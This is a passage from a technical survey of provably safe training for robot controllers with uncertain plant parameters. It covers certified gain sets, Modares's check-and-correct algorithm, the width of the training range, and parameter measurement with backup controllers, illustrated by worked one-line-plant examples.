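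Junnarkar and colleagues also measured the undecided area in a companion experiment with an outside disturbance instead of an uncertain gain. After joint training, their search found no violation in an area of 13.1, and the verifier certified 12.5 of it. This left less than 5% undecided, so a finer proof could have certified little more for that controller and certificate.

### Optimizing the average within a certified set

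All the methods so far train first and prove afterward, so the final proof can fail. Another approach works out which policies are safe and allows training to choose only among them. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, did this for ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many regions of the state space. They divided both the states and the possible linear controllers into cells, then used reachability analysis to exclude combinations that could lead the robot to an obstacle. During training, they repeatedly moved the network's weights back into the safe set. This guarantees that the robot avoids the obstacles, but not that it reaches its goal. Their model had no uncertain plant parameters.

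Modares applies a similar idea to domain randomization for linear plants. The algorithm minimizes the average cost over sampled plants while requiring stability for every plant in the set. The policy is *u* = *Kx*, where *K* is a matrix of feedback gains. Modares divides the set of plants into cells, each with a *polytope*, a flat-sided region of states, that contains the target. For every plant in the cell, one step must map the polytope into a smaller copy of itself.

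This requirement covers infinitely many plants and states, but checking finitely many of them is enough. The next state is (*A* + *BK*)*x*, where *A* and *B* are the plant's matrices. It is linear in the state and linear in the plant's entries, so the worst case occurs at a corner of the polytope and a corner of the cell. Each pair of corners, combined with each flat side of the polytope, gives one linear inequality on *K*. The gains that satisfy all the inequalities also form a polytope.

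Suppose each step of the one-line plant must reduce the deviation to at most 98% of its previous size for every *b* in [0.5, 1.5]. The endpoints give 1.2 − 0.5*k* ≤ 0.98 at *b* = 0.5 and 1.5*k* − 1.2 ≤ 0.98 at *b* = 1.5. Every *k* from 0.44 to 1.453 is therefore certified before training begins.

Each round of the algorithm then has a check-and-correct step:

1. It calculates a change in *K* that lowers the average cost over a fixed sample of plants, using a quadratic approximation of the cost.
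2. It checks whether the new *K* satisfies all the inequalities. If it doesn't, the algorithm instead takes the *K* that minimizes the same approximation among those that do.
3. It checks the length of the change. The approximation assumes that the typical spread of the states stays the same when *K* changes. The algorithm shortens the change until a bound on the resulting error guarantees that the cost does not rise. It may then try longer changes in the same direction, but only within the certified polytope.

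If the first step produced a candidate *k* = 1.5 for the one-line plant, the second would reduce it to 1.453. Every resulting *K* stabilizes every plant in the set, and the average cost over the sample never increases.

The guarantee for the real robot assumes a linear plant with noisy measurements of its full state. It also assumes that the plant's true matrices lie in the set, which Modares estimates from data with a stated probability. The algorithm needs a starting gain that already has certificates. As in the two-by-two example, the proof does not cover parameters that move between cells. The algorithm converges to a gain that no small permitted change would improve, but this may not be the best gain in the certified set.

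Modares tested the algorithm on a simulated plant with three state variables. Two of its couplings could lie between 0.05 and 0.95, while the other entries were known almost exactly. Dividing the range of one coupling into four cells produced 6,672 combinations of corners and sides, but 21 inequalities remained after the redundant ones were removed. The algorithm used 40 sampled plants and stopped after 97 rounds. The stability correction was active in every round because the gain with the lowest average cost lay outside the certified set.

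For comparison, Modares trained a gain by ordinary domain randomization with fresh random plants at each update.

| | Ordinary domain randomization | Certified algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Largest growth factor over the whole set | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Average cost | lowest | 8.2% higher |

The ordinary gain stabilized all 20,000 sampled plants, with a largest growth factor of 0.96. If the draws were independent of training, the probability that the gain fails on a plant from the same distribution is at most 0.023%, with 99% confidence. The gain still fails in a corner of the set where both couplings are large, which the samples almost never reached because they were drawn from a bell curve around the center. More training on the same average would not have helped, because even the gain that minimizes that average is unstable in the corner.

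In this one example, the 8.2% is the performance lost by requiring stability over the whole set. The final gain lies on the boundary of the certified set, where the theory guarantees convergence but gives no rate.

The method applies only to linear plants and linear policies because the corner argument requires both to be linear. With a neural policy, the next state is a nonlinear function of the state and the weights. The worst state can then lie anywhere in the polytope, and the safe weights need not form a convex set, so a straight step between two safe policies can pass through unsafe ones. Even for linear plants, the number of corners of a box doubles with each uncertain entry, reaching 4,096 with twelve entries.

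### Training more widely than the certificate

A certificate has to cover the deployment set, but training can cover a wider range. The argument for wider training is that a policy is more likely to fail near the edge of its training range, so that edge should lie outside the values the robot will meet.

The one-line plant shows how this can help or do harm. Suppose training chooses the *k* with the smallest worst-case multiplier.

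| Training range | Chosen *k* | Gains it stabilizes | Slowest multiplier on [0.5, 1.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.167 to 1.833 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 to 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.133 to 1.467 | 1.05 (unstable) |

Extending the training range upward raises the upper limit of stability by a fifth. It also slows the controller, which at *b* = 0.5 takes 13 steps instead of 10 to reduce a deviation to 1% of its size. Extending the range downward to 0.1 gives *k* = 1.5 again, because weak actuators need strong feedback. The policy trained on this wider range is then no longer certified over the original range.

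The evidence from robots is indirect. Xie and colleagues' quadruped tolerated delays well beyond its training range, but in another experiment randomization reduced the added mass it could carry. Shen and Chou start training with larger sets of initial states than they need and shrink them to the target size, mainly to stabilize early training. None of these researchers, nor Modares or Junnarkar and colleagues, measured how the certified parameter interval changes with the width of the training range.

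The reply that wider training reduces performance has better support. Randomization lowered the quadruped's top trotting speed, and Dai and colleagues' biped learned to walk on its knees. The sensible width therefore depends on the robot. An engineer can train at several widths, compare the cells of the deployment set each time, and keep the best-performing policy that is certified over the whole set. Trying many policies makes the result of a random test less reliable, but it does not affect the validity of a proof.

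### Measuring the robot instead

If no policy can be certified over the whole deployment set, the engineer can try to shrink that set. Weighing a robot before use can replace a wide mass interval with a narrow one, and a payload limit can keep it narrow. A single measurement is less useful for floor friction, which can change at the next step. The measurement must also bound the parameter, whereas a training distribution fitted to data gives a best estimate, which may lie outside the certified interval's safe margin without warning.

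For the one-line plant, an engineer can find the gain by applying a known action and calculating

*b* = (next *x* − 1.2*x*) / *u*.

If each reading of *x* is wrong by at most 0.002, the error in the estimate of *b* is at most 0.0044/|*u*|. Suppose an action of 0.1 gives an estimate of 1.42. The true gain then lies between 1.376 and 1.464, a range that extends beyond the certified interval [0.5, 1.45]. If an action of 0.4 gives the same estimate, the range narrows to between 1.409 and 1.431, and the certificate applies. Stronger actions give more precise estimates but also disturb the robot more.

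Data do not always narrow the set quickly. Modares's method combines prior bounds with recorded data, and in theory the set shrinks to the true plant as the data accumulate. In the numerical example, though, the range of each poorly known coupling was still 0.9 wide after 100 data points. If the set contains the true plant with 99% probability, the controller is guaranteed to stabilize that plant with at least 99% probability.

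Parameters can drift after the measurement, so the robot may need to repeat it during use. A monitor could recalculate the interval for *b* and switch to a backup controller, or stop the robot, when the interval no longer fits inside the certified one. Normal operation provides little information about *b*. At a deviation of 0.01, the policy's action is only 0.015, which leaves an error of ±0.29 in the estimated gain. The monitor would have to add small test actions or wait for a larger deviation.

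The proof must also cover the delay in detecting a change. If the gain suddenly rises to 1.5 while the deviation is at most 1, the deviation stays below 3 for 22 steps. A monitor that detects the change and switches to a suitable backup controller within that time can keep the robot inside the limit, even though the original policy is unstable at the new gain. The backup controller must be certified for every state in which it might take over.

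A robot can also handle a wide range by measuring the gain and choosing among several policies. No single *k* stabilizes every gain from 0.1 to 1.5, but *k* = 3 works from 0.067 to 0.733 and *k* = 1.2 works from 0.167 to 1.833. The robot could use the first policy when its estimated gain is below 0.45 and the second otherwise. The system then remains stable even if the estimate is wrong by up to 0.28.
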